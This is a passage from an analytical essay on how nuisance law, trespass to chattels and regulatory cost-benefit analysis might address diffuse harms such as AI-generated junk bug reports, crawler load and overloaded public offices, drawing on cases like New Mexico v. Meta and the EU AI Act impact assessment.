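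Private nuisance is a separate claim that protects people's use and enjoyment of their land, usually against a neighbour's smoke, noise or smell. A volunteer who loses evenings to false bug reports could not bring this claim, because the reports do not make their home any harder to live in.

### Rights that belong to everyone

A large number of victims is not enough to make a harm a public nuisance. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American injury law that judges often follow, explains common rights with the example of a polluted stream. If the pollution only stops fifty or a hundred riverside owners from using the water on their land, it is not a public nuisance for that reason alone, though each owner may have a private claim. It is a public nuisance if it closes a public beach or kills the fish in a navigable stream, because everyone in the community loses something.

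The 2,000 software projects in the earlier example look more like the riverside owners, since each loses its own volunteers' time. A court or benefits office is more like the beach, because anyone may need it and longer queues make it less useful to everyone who does.

A private person who wants damages for a public nuisance must usually show a special injury, meaning a harm different in kind from what everyone else suffers. If a company blocks a public road, a driver who crashes into the barrier can sue, but a commuter who takes the detour twice a day cannot. Even if the commuter loses more time than anyone else, the delay is the same kind of harm that others suffer. The rule spares courts many lawsuits over one barrier, but it leaves public officials to deal with nuisances that cause only small losses to each person, and those officials may have other priorities.

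### Many contributors who each add little

Under the Restatement, a company that contributes to a nuisance cannot escape liability by pointing to other contributors. According to a comment on contributions that would be harmless alone, someone who puts a little waste into a clean stream may be acting reasonably, but may not be if they know that others' waste has brought the stream close to serious pollution. Parfit's group explanation of the Harmless Torturers also depends on what each contributor knows.

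Few people who send a false bug report know how many others are being sent. A chatbot company can see far more of the total because the requests pass through its servers, and the volunteers who receive the reports can tell it how its output is being used. Under the Restatement's reasoning, the company's conduct could become unreasonable after such a warning, even if no individual sender's does.

### Stopping the cement plant or charging for the dust

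Once a court finds a nuisance, it has to decide whether to stop the activity or let it continue if the defendant pays damages. The best-known case on this is *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), a private nuisance case from New York. A cement plant near Albany covered its neighbours in dust and shook their houses. The plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people, while the permanent damage to the neighbours who sued came to $185,000.

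Under New York's existing rule, a judge would have ordered the plant to stop, even if stopping cost the company far more than the dust cost its neighbours. The state's highest court instead issued an injunction that would end once the company paid the neighbours for their permanent losses. The company could then continue making cement and emitting dust. Judge Matthew Jasen dissented, objecting that the court was licensing a continuing wrong for a fee and that the company would have no reason to reduce the dust once it had paid.

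The damages in *Boomer* compensated only the neighbours who sued. Suppose the dust had also cost 100,000 people farther away $2 a year each in extra cleaning. One year's loss to them would have exceeded the neighbours' permanent damages but would not have changed what the company paid. The majority thought that cleaning the air was a job for governments, not private lawsuits. A public nuisance case can include those 100,000 people because the state sues on everyone's behalf.

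### New Mexico's case against Meta

The largest recent test of that idea for a technology company is *New Mexico v. Meta*. The state sued in December 2023, alleging that Facebook and Instagram harmed children, and the court heard the case in two parts. In the first, a jury decided whether Meta had misled young users about the risks, in breach of the state's Unfair Practices Act. Jurors estimated how many people under 18 had used the platforms because they were not properly informed, or would not have used them if they had been. They settled on 75,000 and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

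The jurors counted one violation per young person. If they had counted one for each month that each of the 75,000 used the platforms, a single year would have produced 900,000 violations and a maximum penalty of $4.5 billion. In a second New Mexico case, in September 2026, another jury found that Meta had broken the same law 43 million times in connection with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. That is about twenty violations for every resident of the state, so the unit can't have been one resident. Smalley (2026), in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*, reports that the state was first awarded $220 billion and that the judge cut this to $25 billion, or about $580 per violation. Meta plans to appeal, according to Katz (2026), in *Meta Hit With $25 Billion Fine in Cambridge Analytica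 Privacy Case*. As with White Castle's finger scans, the number of violations was so large that the penalty depended mostly on the judge's discretion.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second part of the first case, on public nuisance, without a jury. Meta's lawyers argued by analogy that a court may order a polluting factory to stop its emissions and repair the existing harm, but may not close the factory or make it treat illnesses that the smoke did not cause. Biedscheid accepted the analogy but used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

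Meta objected that its services were private and that many individual injuries do not add up to the loss of a public right. Biedscheid agreed that the state had to show harm to a common right, and he found that harm in the effects on schools, hospitals and police, which serve everyone. School staff testified that pupils checked social media in class and that dealing with the consequences took up their days. A psychiatrist described children sleeping in emergency room hallways because no psychiatric bed was free.

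The evidence on what caused these harms is less settled than the finding. One of the state's experts, Zachary Ward, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. His estimate covers all social media, not just Meta's platforms, and relies partly on a 2023 survey. It is hard to tell from a survey taken at one time whether social media makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers use it more. Another expert testified that most studies following teenagers over time, and experiments in which people cut down their use, pointed to social media as a cause. Meta's experts replied that the research did not definitively prove this. Biedscheid thought their standard was too strict and looked at the evidence as a whole.

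### Police and "junk tips"

Part of the case closely resembles the flood of false bug reports. American technology companies report suspected child abuse material to a national clearinghouse, which passes these "CyberTips" to the police. Meta often sent reports that no person had looked at, and the police then needed a warrant to open them. The commander of the state's investigative unit testified that about three quarters of Meta's reports for New Mexico required a warrant, a higher share than for any other platform, and that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips".

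Meta argued that the shortage of police was a separate cause of the harm. A chatbot company might make the same argument about an understaffed benefits office. Biedscheid answered that Meta could not pass on the consequences of problems created on its platforms and then blame the agencies for failing to cope. He ordered Meta to have a person review every report of new abuse material involving New Mexico users before sending it.

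The order moves part of the work of checking from the recipient back to the sender. Federal law requires companies to report such material when they know of it, and careful review could delay an urgent report. Biedscheid told Meta to do the reviews quickly. He did not calculate how many hours the police had lost, and did not need to, since the remedy was a change in the company's procedure.

### A fund for the clean-up

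Biedscheid noted that American teenagers were more likely to use YouTube or TikTok every day than Instagram, and that criminals mainly used Snapchat to blackmail children with intimate images. Although Meta was far from the only contributor, he held it liable because its platforms were a substantial factor in the harm, following a 2017 California decision against makers of lead paint. The California judges had written that "Proportionality is not a causation issue". Under that approach, a company's share of the harm affects how much it pays, not whether it is liable.

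Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into an abatement fund. He could find no earlier case of a New Mexico court doing this. Of the total, $420 million is for treatment, $90 million is for screening, and the rest is for prevention, referrals and administration. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid allowed five years because a longer one would pay to treat harms that do not yet exist. He also reduced most of the amounts to reflect Meta's market share. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* compares the fund to an environmental clean-up, whereas the jury's $375 million punishes past conduct.

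Meta also relied on Section 230, the federal law under which a website is not treated as the publisher of what its users post. Biedscheid rejected the defence because the state was complaining about the design of the platforms, not particular posts. But he declined to restrict recommendation algorithms, autoplay or endless scrolling, partly because such orders would affect how posts appear and might violate Section 230 or the First Amendment, which protects free speech. He also worried that restricting one company would send its users to competitors, and said that legislators or agencies should make rules for a whole industry.

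He also denied the state an independent monitor because its proposal let the monitor choose the standards as well as check compliance with them. He declined to end encryption on Facebook, and concluded that federal children's privacy law prevented him from making Meta collect personal data from children to check their ages.

Most of the measures he did order are easy to verify. Meta must turn off most notifications to New Mexico users under 18 at night and during school hours, hide "like" counts on their accounts by default, and limit them to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. It must also prevent them from having romantic or sexual conversations with its chatbots. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, expects other states' attorneys general to cite such measures because anyone can check whether a company has complied.

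The decision may not take effect soon. ICLE (2026), a law and economics think tank that criticised the jury verdict, wrote in May that it expected an appeal. Biedscheid also prepared for one, and the five-year period he set pauses during any appeal if Meta posts a bond, which guarantees payment if it loses.

### Courts that have refused

Other courts have treated public nuisance much more narrowly, especially in cases about opioid painkillers. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court reversed a trial judge's order that Johnson & Johnson pay $465 million towards the state's addiction crisis. It held that nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product, and warned of "unlimited and unprincipled liability" for manufacturers. The court stressed that the company had sold only about 3% of Oklahoma's prescription opioids and had no control over the pills after the sale.

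In 2024 the Ohio Supreme Court ended an opioid case in which two counties had won about $650 million from pharmacy chains. The majority read a state law on harmful products as abolishing nuisance claims that arise from selling a product, so the ruling matters most in states with similar statutes. Biedscheid cited a 2025 opioid decision that went the other way, in which a federal appeals court held that West Virginia law allows a judge to make a company pay for cleaning up a public nuisance.

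The Oklahoma argument about control is weaker against an online service. A drug company cannot change a pill in someone's medicine cabinet, but Meta can change Instagram every day, and a chatbot company can limit how many bug reports one account generates. The argument would fit better if someone wrote the reports with a downloaded model on their own computer, because its developer could not intervene.

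School districts have had mixed results. Four of them, from California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, sued social media companies in Los Angeles over the cost of dealing with distracted and troubled pupils. All four claimed public nuisance, alleging substantial interference with the running of their schools (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2024). The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, dismissed their claims, which included the costs of extra discipline, staff training and communication with parents (Insurance Journal, 2024). At a hearing in August 2026, the appeal judges questioned whether companies could be made to cover such costs (Dinzeo, 2026, *California court questions schools districts' bid to recover social media costs*). In November they declined to revive the lawsuits, agreeing that the districts could not pursue nuisance or negligence (Law360, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools'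 Social Media Suits*).

That outcome is hard to reconcile with Biedscheid's, since both cases involved disruption to schools. One difference is that New Mexico sued on behalf of the public to remedy continuing harm, while the districts wanted to recover their own costs. But a federal judge applying other states' law has been more receptive to school districts. In February 2026 she let a Kentucky district's nuisance claim proceed towards trial (MLex's *Social media companies fail to get judgment against school district* (2026)). Meta settled with that district in May, but about 1,200 other districts still had claims (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026)). How Section 230 applies to those cases is also unresolved. A federal appeals court ruled in August that it could not yet hear the companies' appeal on that issue (EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies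 Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026)).

### The speech objection

Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects to the New Mexico decision because of its effect on speech. In *Lessons from New Mexico* (2026), he argues that states are using nuisance law to fund enormous abatement programmes and to make judges redesign services whose business is speech. Part of the dispute is whether a platform's design can be separated from the speech it carries. In *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (2026), Calvert had already criticised a $6 million verdict in Los Angeles that depended on that separation. The jury attributed a young woman's harm to the design of Instagram and YouTube and not to the posts she saw there.

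Older case law supports the objection. In *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980), the US Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that let judges ban future film showings as a public nuisance, because restrictions on expression require stricter procedures than ordinary nuisance cases. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argues that modern nuisance lawsuits indirectly restrict expression in the same way when they challenge a company's marketing.

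Biedscheid avoided the hardest part of this problem by not ordering changes to the algorithms. Hiding like counts does not remove anyone's post, and a night-time pause on notifications applies regardless of their content. A remedy for floods of AI-generated text could take the same approach. A daily limit on how many complaints one account may file automatically would apply to all subjects, whereas an order forbidding a chatbot to write complaints about a particular agency would restrict speech because of its subject. Even a neutral limit could be unlawful if it stopped people from exercising their right to petition the government.

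On June 1, 2026, Florida filed a lawsuit, still pending, that includes a nuisance claim against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that the company hid ChatGPT's risks and that the product encourages self-harm and violence and causes addiction, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). These are mostly serious harms to particular people. A win for Florida would make it easier to bring a nuisance claim against an AI company, but it would not settle whether wasted time can be a public nuisance.

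### Small loads on other people's computers

The owner of a computer system has another possible claim, trespass to chattels, which protects movable property against interference that falls short of theft. American lawyers revived it in the 1990s to fight spam. Two California cases differ in emphasis on how much interference the claim requires.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge, a website that compared prices across auction sites, was sending its software to eBay about 100,000 times a day. eBay had objected and blocked 169 of the internet addresses involved, but the visits continued through other addresses. They made up at most about 1.5% of the requests that eBay received. The federal judge did not think eBay had shown that this load alone would cause it irreparable harm, but he ordered Bidder's Edge to stop because other companies would probably do the same if he allowed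 it, and together they could slow or crash the site.

The judge counted a small harm by asking what would happen if it became common, whereas in the Restatement's polluted stream the other contributors are already polluting. His approach is easy to abuse, since many harmless activities would cause trouble if everybody did them at once, so a court needs some reason to expect imitation. The judge had one, because eBay's listings were valuable to any price-comparison business.

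The California Supreme Court defined trespass more narrowly in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees over nearly two years. Intel told him to stop and tried to block him. The court held, by four votes to three, that he had not committed trespass, because his emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. The majority accepted that a flood of messages could impair a system, and read the eBay decision as based on the threat that others would copy Bidder's Edge. They found no comparable threat in Hamidi's case.

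Intel had also complained about the time its employees spent reading and discussing the emails. If each of the 210,000 messages had taken one minute, Intel would have lost 3,500 hours. The court did not regard this as an injury to the computers, and compared the claim to saying that an unpleasant letter damages the recipient's mailbox. Under this rule, false bug reports that each waste 45 minutes of a volunteer's time are not a trespass, however many arrive, unless they slow or fill the system that receives them. The tort therefore does not cover the time spent checking the reports, which is nearly all of the harm.

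### AI crawlers

This law fits AI companies' crawlers better, because their load falls on machines. Crawlers are programs that copy web pages for training models or answering questions. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and video had grown by half since January 2024, largely because of automated copying. But a site owner who sues one company may have trouble showing that this company caused the damage.

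Suppose a volunteer-run site can handle 100 requests a second, and its human visitors make 40. A request then takes about 17 milliseconds on average, by the queue formula used earlier. If 55 companies each send a crawler that makes one request a second, the average rises to 200 milliseconds, twelve times as long, and short bursts of traffic may make the site fail. If the owner persuaded one company to stop, the average would fall only to 167 milliseconds. Each company could fairly say that the site would be nearly as slow without its crawler.

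A judge who followed the eBay decision would have little difficulty allowing the claim, because the imitators that the court predicted in 2000 have already arrived in this example. A court applying *Hamidi* would probably allow it too, provided that the owner could document the slowdown and the court considered the crawlers' combined effect. The cases become harder when a site has plenty of spare capacity. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a trespass claim by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects web data, because X had not plausibly alleged that the collection impaired its servers. A large company that buys more servers to keep its site fast may therefore weaken its own claim, unless the court counts the cost of those servers as the harm.

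A site owner who wins usually gets an order to stop, and can then refuse access or set a price. *Boomer* suggests an alternative, in which crawlers may continue if they pay for the capacity they use. That might suit 55 companies that each impose a small cost, but the court would have to calculate what each one owes, which an order to stop doesn't require.

### Flooded offices

Public nuisance seems a better fit than trespass for a public office that receives more AI-written requests than it can read. The office serves everyone, as the schools and hospitals in New Mexico do, and the harm does not have to come from one incident or exceed a fixed sum. The state would not have to identify the thousands of people who sent the requests if it could show that an AI company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. Suppose an overloaded court needs twenty extra clerks for five years at $80,000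 a year each, a total of $8 million. If one company's chatbot accounted for 40% of the extra work, a judge who followed Biedscheid's method might order the company to pay about $3.2 million.

Under the California lead-paint decision, public bodies that sue on behalf of the public could recover money only for future work, not for what they had already spent on repairing the harm. An agency that had used overtime to work through a backlog therefore could not recover the overtime pay from the company.

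The state would also have to show that the interference was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that the office was busy. In most of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, the applicants acted in good faith, and helping such people fill in a form is not comparable to pollution. The argument is stronger against a company that sells software for sending thousands of invented complaints, or one that keeps sending unchecked reports after the recipient has objected, as Meta did with its tips to the police.

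Volunteer maintainers have a harder case. They could argue that checking false reports is a special injury, different in kind from the delay that the software's users suffer. But they would first have to show that the public has a right to a working reporting channel at a private project. The maintainers of a project as widely used as curl might persuade an attorney general that slower security fixes threaten public safety, but the maintainer of an obscure program probably could not.

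Some states make it easier to bring such a case. New Mexico's statute lets any private citizen sue in the state's name to end a public nuisance, and requires a losing defendant to pay the citizen's reasonable legal fees. It does not provide for damages, so a volunteer who won would get a court order against future floods but no compensation for the time already lost.

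## Counting small harms in regulatory impact assessment

A nuisance lawsuit requires a harm that has already happened and an official willing to sue. A regulator can write a rule before the harm grows, but governments usually require a regulatory impact assessment first, which is an official estimate of the costs and benefits of the rule and its alternatives. This method seems well suited to diffuse harms because the analyst adds up effects across the whole population, so nobody needs standing, a lawyer or a loss above some fixed size. But the total includes only effects that have been quantified, and most of the hours lost to generated text have not been.

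### An invented rule, step by step

In an invented example, a rule requires anyone who submits reports with automated software to identify themselves and respect limits that recipients post, such as two reports a month from one sender. The rule costs senders and the platforms they use $6 million a year. As in the earlier example, the harm is the $10.1 million worth of time that 2,000 software projects lose each year checking junk reports.

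US federal agencies can follow *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews major rules before agencies issue them. After explaining why a rule is needed, the analyst defines a baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. Assuming that each project will keep getting 14 junk reports a month could overstate the harm, because false reports to curl had nearly stopped by spring 2026 without any new law. If junk halved every year on its own, the harm would be $10.1 million in the first year and $5 million in the second, when even a perfect rule would cost more than it saved. For a public office whose requests grow every year, a constant baseline would understate the harm.

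The analyst then compares options. Suppose the posted limits alone would cost $2 million and prevent half of the harm, and identification would cost another $4 million and prevent a further fifth. The package would save about $7.1 million for $6 million, but identification would save only $2 million for its $4 million, so the limits alone would be the better rule. If nobody can enforce the limits without knowing who is sending, the package is the only option.

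Costs are usually easier to estimate than benefits. A platform can work out how many engineers it would need and what it pays them. The analyst first measures benefits in physical units, here hours of checking and days of delay, then converts them into money where a defensible price exists. Effects without a price are left out of the total, even if the analyst describes them carefully.

Costs and benefits that arrive later count for less. As HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* explains, discounting expresses sums from different years as a single "present value". For a yearly benefit $B_t$, a yearly cost $C_t$ and a discount rate $r$, the present value of a rule that lasts $T$ years is

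$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{B_t - C_t}{(1+r)^t}.$$

The invented rule's costs and savings each stay the same from year to year, so the discount rate changes the size of the result but not its sign. The rate could change the sign if the senders instead paid $45 million at the start to prevent $6 million of harm a year for ten years. Those benefits are worth about $51 million at 3% and $42 million at 7%, so the rule would pass only at the lower rate.

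The last two steps deal with distribution and uncertainty. A plain total counts a dollar the same whoever loses it, so moving the work from unpaid volunteers to companies does not in itself change the total. A separate account of who gains and who loses would show this shift and whether the limits shut out people who rely on software to write. For uncertainty, the analyst varies the doubtful inputs and reports how the result changes.

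### American, European and British guidance

American agencies follow OMB's Circular A-4. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that a November 2023 revision replaced the 2003 text and applied to proposed rules from March 2024. President Trump signed an executive order in January 2025 telling OMB to restore the 2003 text, and OMB did so that February. Eight peer reviewers had commented on the 2023 draft, and one of them, the economist Cordes (2026), later published an account of it. EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data, reports in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that nearly ten months after the order OMB had not sought peer review or public comment on the reversal, although critics think a statute requires peer review. The 2023 revision of a companion circular on federal spending was still in place when Robinson compared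 the two circulars in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, so the government could then analyse a subsidy and a regulation with the same aim under different rules.

Returning to the 2003 text lowers the value of benefits that arrive late, because it uses discount rates of 3% and 7% while the revision used 2%. The change matters less for lost minutes. Neither version sets a minimum loss per person. The 2003 text requires agencies to describe effects they cannot price, judge how important they are, and use break-even analysis when those effects could decide the matter. The revision's treatment of such effects was more contentious. The economist Kenkel objected that the draft revision departed from standard practice on them, as well as on distribution and discounting.

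Agencies must submit a full analysis if a rule's benefits, costs or transfers reach $100 million in any one year, according to OMB's answers to agencies' questions. They may not add the three together, and a rule with $50 million of benefits and $49 million of costs does not qualify on this test. The invented rule doesn't qualify either, because there would have to be about ten times as many junk reports for the checking time to reach $100 million. A rule can also qualify if it would materially harm a sector of the economy, public health or local governments, among other things. The rule itself must do the harm, so a rule that spares a sector $10 million of damage does not qualify this way.

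The EU's current rules are guidelines from November 2021 and a toolbox from December 2025, both on the European Commission's *Better regulation* page. Officials are supposed to quantify effects where they can and describe the rest. An earlier edition, the European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2023), includes "hassle costs" such as waiting and delay among the burdens that legislation can cause, but does not require officials to apply every tool. In an April 2026 communication, the Commission promised initiatives with "simplicity by design" and said that changes to the guidelines and toolbox would follow gradually.

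British officials have the most explicit permission to count effects that have no money value. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's manual for appraising proposals, bases value for money on costs and benefits with and without a money value, along with distribution and risk. The Treasury also wants officials to rely less on the benefit-cost ratio (benefits divided by costs). According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, a ratio below one does not automatically mean poor value. A British official could therefore recommend the invented rule even if the checking time it saved were worth only $5 million, by arguing that faster security fixes were worth the $1 million shortfall. The official doesn't have to make that argument, and it can't come up unless somebody knows about the delay.

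### Minutes that the state counts

The US government records small losses of time, but only those it causes itself. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that puts the same questions to ten or more people must estimate how long they will take to answer, including the time to read the instructions and find the records. The Office of Management and Budget must approve each form, for at most three years at a time. Agencies' estimates total roughly ten billion hours a year.

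If an agency sent the software projects 336,000 questionnaires that took 45 minutes each, it would have to publish the total of 252,000 hours, invite comments on it and persuade OMB that the answers were worth the time. Private senders can impose the same burden without anyone's approval, and no official inventory records the lost hours.

The Act covers rules that make people disclose information to one another, so the agency might have to estimate how long senders would spend identifying themselves under the invented rule. If each of the 33,600 senders in the earlier example spent five minutes on this, the total would be 2,800 hours. But the 45 minutes that a maintainer spends on a junk report don't count as paperwork under the Act, because no agency asked for that work.

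Agencies count only some of their own staff's time. An agency that wants approval for a form also estimates what it will cost the government to process the answers. It makes no such estimate for unsolicited letters and complaints, which include many of the long documents that chatbots now help people write.

### Who answers a consultation

Agencies get much of their information from people who respond to published drafts, mostly those with a lot to lose. If twenty companies share the cost of the invented rule, each pays $300,000 a year. A response that raised the chance of defeating the rule by one percentage point would be worth $3,000 to each company for each year of the rule. If the rule would spare each project 70% of its $5,040 loss, a response that raised the chance of adoption by one percentage point would be worth $35 to a project. A company can attach invoices and engineers' estimates,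 but a project's maintainer would first have to start timing each report, which is more unpaid work.

The EU's experience with AI fits this pattern, though not perfectly. Citizens made up 35% of the roughly 1,200 respondents to the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, or about 400 people out of 450 million. In June 2026, more than 60 civil society groups, trade unions and academics wrote to the Commission, arguing that its new approach would tilt the process further towards companies at the expense of the public. The digital rights group epicenter.works published the letter (*A slide away from better regulation, not progress towards it*, 2026). *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026), by The Good Lobby, one of the signatories, adds that the changes would make it easier to skip impact assessments and consultations, and reports that a Commission director has answered the letter point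 by point.

AI could reduce the imbalance, because a maintainer can now draft a respectable consultation response in minutes. But it could also make it easier to submit fake comments in bulk, which was a problem even before modern chatbots. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. An agency that receives millions of fluent comments has to find out which ones describe real losses, and may end up trusting the companies that can document theirs with invoices.

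### Benefits without a figure

Agencies put a money value on costs more often than on benefits. In the early 2010s, OMB's yearly reports to Congress listed money values for both in fewer than a third of major rules. Many of the other rules only changed federal payments, so that share understates how often agencies valued both where it mattered. For AI rules, the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* found that most analyses concentrate on the cost of compliance, which it calls an important first step that leaves out effects such as consumer trust.

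Leaving a benefit unquantified does not formally value it at zero, but it can have much the same effect. A draft of the 2003 Circular allowed agencies to let unquantified benefits decide close cases but warned against using them as "trump cards". The Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, replied in *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* that agencies would then have to put a price on a benefit if they wanted anyone to count it. OMB had a reason for the warning, since an agency that could defend any rule by citing an unmeasurable benefit would not need an analysis. But the warning affects diffuse harms more than others, because measuring them means gathering data on small losses to thousands of people.

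The order that revived the 2003 Circular also tells agencies to offset the cost of each new rule by removing the costs of at least ten old ones. This requirement counts only costs, so the invented rule's $6 million would need an offset even if the rule prevented $60 million of harm. The legal scholar Farber (2026) argues in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that American agencies now seem to overlook key benefits of the rules they are rolling back. Removing a rule also removes the protection it gave, and few people will notice the loss if that protection was thinly spread.

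### Does the invented rule break even?

When an analyst knows a rule's cost better than its effect, break-even analysis reverses the question and asks how effective the rule must be to pay for itself. For the invented rule,

$$\text{share of harm to prevent} = \frac{\text{annual cost}}{\text{annual harm}} = \frac{6}{10.1} \approx 60\%.$$

Officials who expect the rule to prevent 70% of the harm should adopt it, and those who expect 50% should not. The table shows how the answer changes with the value of an hour, the share of junk that AI causes, and the number of projects that close. Each closure again counts as 2,000 hours, and we assume the rule prevents the same share of closures as of junk.

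| Assumption | Annual harm | Share to prevent to break even | Yearly result if the rule prevents 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour is worth $40, all junk counts | $10.1 million | 60% | Gain of $1.1 million |
| An hour is worth $15 | $3.8 million | Cannot break even | Loss of $3.4 million |
| An hour is worth $100 | $25.2 million | 24% | Gain of $11.6 million |
| Only AI's ten of the 14 monthly reports count | $7.2 million | 83% | Loss of $1.0 million |
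| One project in 100 closes | $11.7 million | 51% | Gain of $2.2 million |
| One project in 20 closes | $18.1 million | 33% | Gain of $6.7 million |
| One in 20 closes, only AI's share counts | $12.9 million | 46% | Gain of $3.0 million |

Changing either of two of the three inputs can reverse the result. At 70% effectiveness, the rule fails if an hour is worth less than about $34, which is not far below the assumed $40. It also fails if people who don't use automation send four of the 14 monthly reports, because a rule for automated senders cannot stop those. Counting project closures, the third input, can only help the rule pass. If one project in 20 closes, the rule passes even when only AI's share counts, but if one in 100 closes, it narrowly fails on that basis. Nobody knows how many projects close, and leaving closures out in effect assumes that there are none.

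None of these figures includes the delay to genuine reports. If only AI's reports count, the rule prevents seven of the 14 junk reports each month and falls $1 million short. By the queue formula used earlier, the average wait for a genuine report then drops from 30 days to less than four. The projects receive 600,000 genuine reports a year, so in the long run the rule saves almost 16 million days of waiting a year. It breaks even if a day's delay costs the sender and the software's users about six cents between them. Some delays do no harm and others leave a serious flaw open to attackers, but officials could judge whether the average cost is above six cents a day without knowing it exactly.

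Small errors in estimating the rule's costs matter just as much. If a genuine report is worth $500 to the software's users, the $1.1 million gain in the first row disappears once the rule deters about 2,100 genuine reports, or one in 280. Someone who uses an automated tool to find a flaw and doesn't want to give their name might not report it. A fair assessor has to look for these people too, and they are as scattered and as unlikely to answer a consultation as the volunteers.

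### What the EU counted for the AI Act

The European Commission assessed its proposal for the AI Act before publishing it in April 2021. Its internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected the first draft and accepted the second. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) reproduces the draft's summary of benefits, which has four entries:

- fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights
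- more trust and legal certainty
- higher uptake of AI
- more beneficial applications

The Commission gave no amount for any of them. It marked two as "not quantifiable", meaning impossible to calculate, and two as "not directly quantifiable", meaning that a calculation would need much more data or many assumptions.

According to the same annex, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for each high-risk application, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts the total cost of compliance at between €100 million and €500 million by 2025. In both of its opinions, the board pressed the officials on whether the costs would keep small firms out of the market, but it did not ask them to put figures on the benefits.

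The assessment does discuss diffuse harms, though only qualitatively. The Commission refused to exempt small AI firms because their products can affect millions of people. Its criteria for classifying systems as high-risk included their ability to scale and affect many people. It also discussed how surveillance affects people who are not being individually watched. It considered banning exploitative profiling and targeting of consumers and voters, but dropped the idea, partly because other EU laws already covered these practices. Lost time and overloaded institutions are not among the six problems the Commission set out to solve, unsurprisingly, since it wrote the assessment more than a year before ChatGPT. Negotiators later added the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which now apply to chatbot makers. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, notes that few assessments examine the changes that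 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU make to a proposal.

Break-even analysis would have let the Commission compare the unpriced benefits with the costs. At the top of the Commission's range, compliance costs come to about €1.11 a year for each of the EU's 450 million people, or a little over three minutes of a person's time valued at €20 an hour. The Commission could have asked whether fewer wrongful rejections by hiring software, fewer unsafe products and less manipulation were together worth three minutes a year of each resident's time. It might well have concluded that they were, although a few people would have gained a lot and most would have noticed nothing.

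The cost figures were uncertain and disputed. The Commission's support study estimated compliance costs at 17% of AI investment, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, while the Commission used 4 to 5%. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) points out that the Commission left out some of the study's cost categories. The Center for Data Innovation (2021), a think tank critical of the proposal, used the same material for its own estimate, which led to headlines about a cost of $36 billion. The think tank said its estimate excluded costs nobody could quantify, such as investment that never happens. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the support study, publicly disputed the think tank's use of its figures.

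Most of the gap between the cost estimates comes from two inputs, the cost of compliance as a share of investment and the share of investment covered by the high-risk rules. The Commission expected AI investment in the EU to reach at most €65 billion in 2025. If compliance costs 4% of investment and 5% of that investment goes to high-risk AI, the yearly cost is €130 million. If compliance costs 17% and every application has to comply, it is €11 billion, about 85 times as much. The second calculation is wrong for the Act as proposed, because most applications fall outside the high-risk rules. The Commission guessed at the costs despite this uncertainty, and it could have made equally rough guesses about some of the benefits.

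### False precision and the rule that always passes

Critics of cost-benefit analysis object that a single number hides how much of it is guesswork. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency projected that scrapping American car emissions standards would bring a net benefit, but an analysis described in Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) found a net loss of $670 billion after correcting the agency's assumptions and accounting errors. An estimate of volunteers' lost time is based on weaker data than the emissions estimates. A regulator who announced that junk reports cost $10,080,000 a year would mislead people, because that figure is the product of four invented or uncertain numbers.

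The objection is right about how officials should report such a figure, but it is a weaker reason to leave the harm out, because a decision that ignores an uncertain loss also rests on a guess about its size. Reporting a range and a break-even point makes that guess visible. Anyone who doubts the hypothetical rule can see that the result depends on whether an hour is worth more than $34, and can argue about that. Agencies can still abuse break-even analysis by declaring that the required share is "plausible". That claim means little without evidence, such as a trial with a hundred projects that measures how many junk reports the rule stops.

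The other objection is that if every lost minute counts, almost any rule will pass. The United States has about 260 million adults. A rule that saved each of them one minute a year would save about 4.3 million hours, worth about $87 million at $20 an hour, and an ambitious agency could find many such savings.

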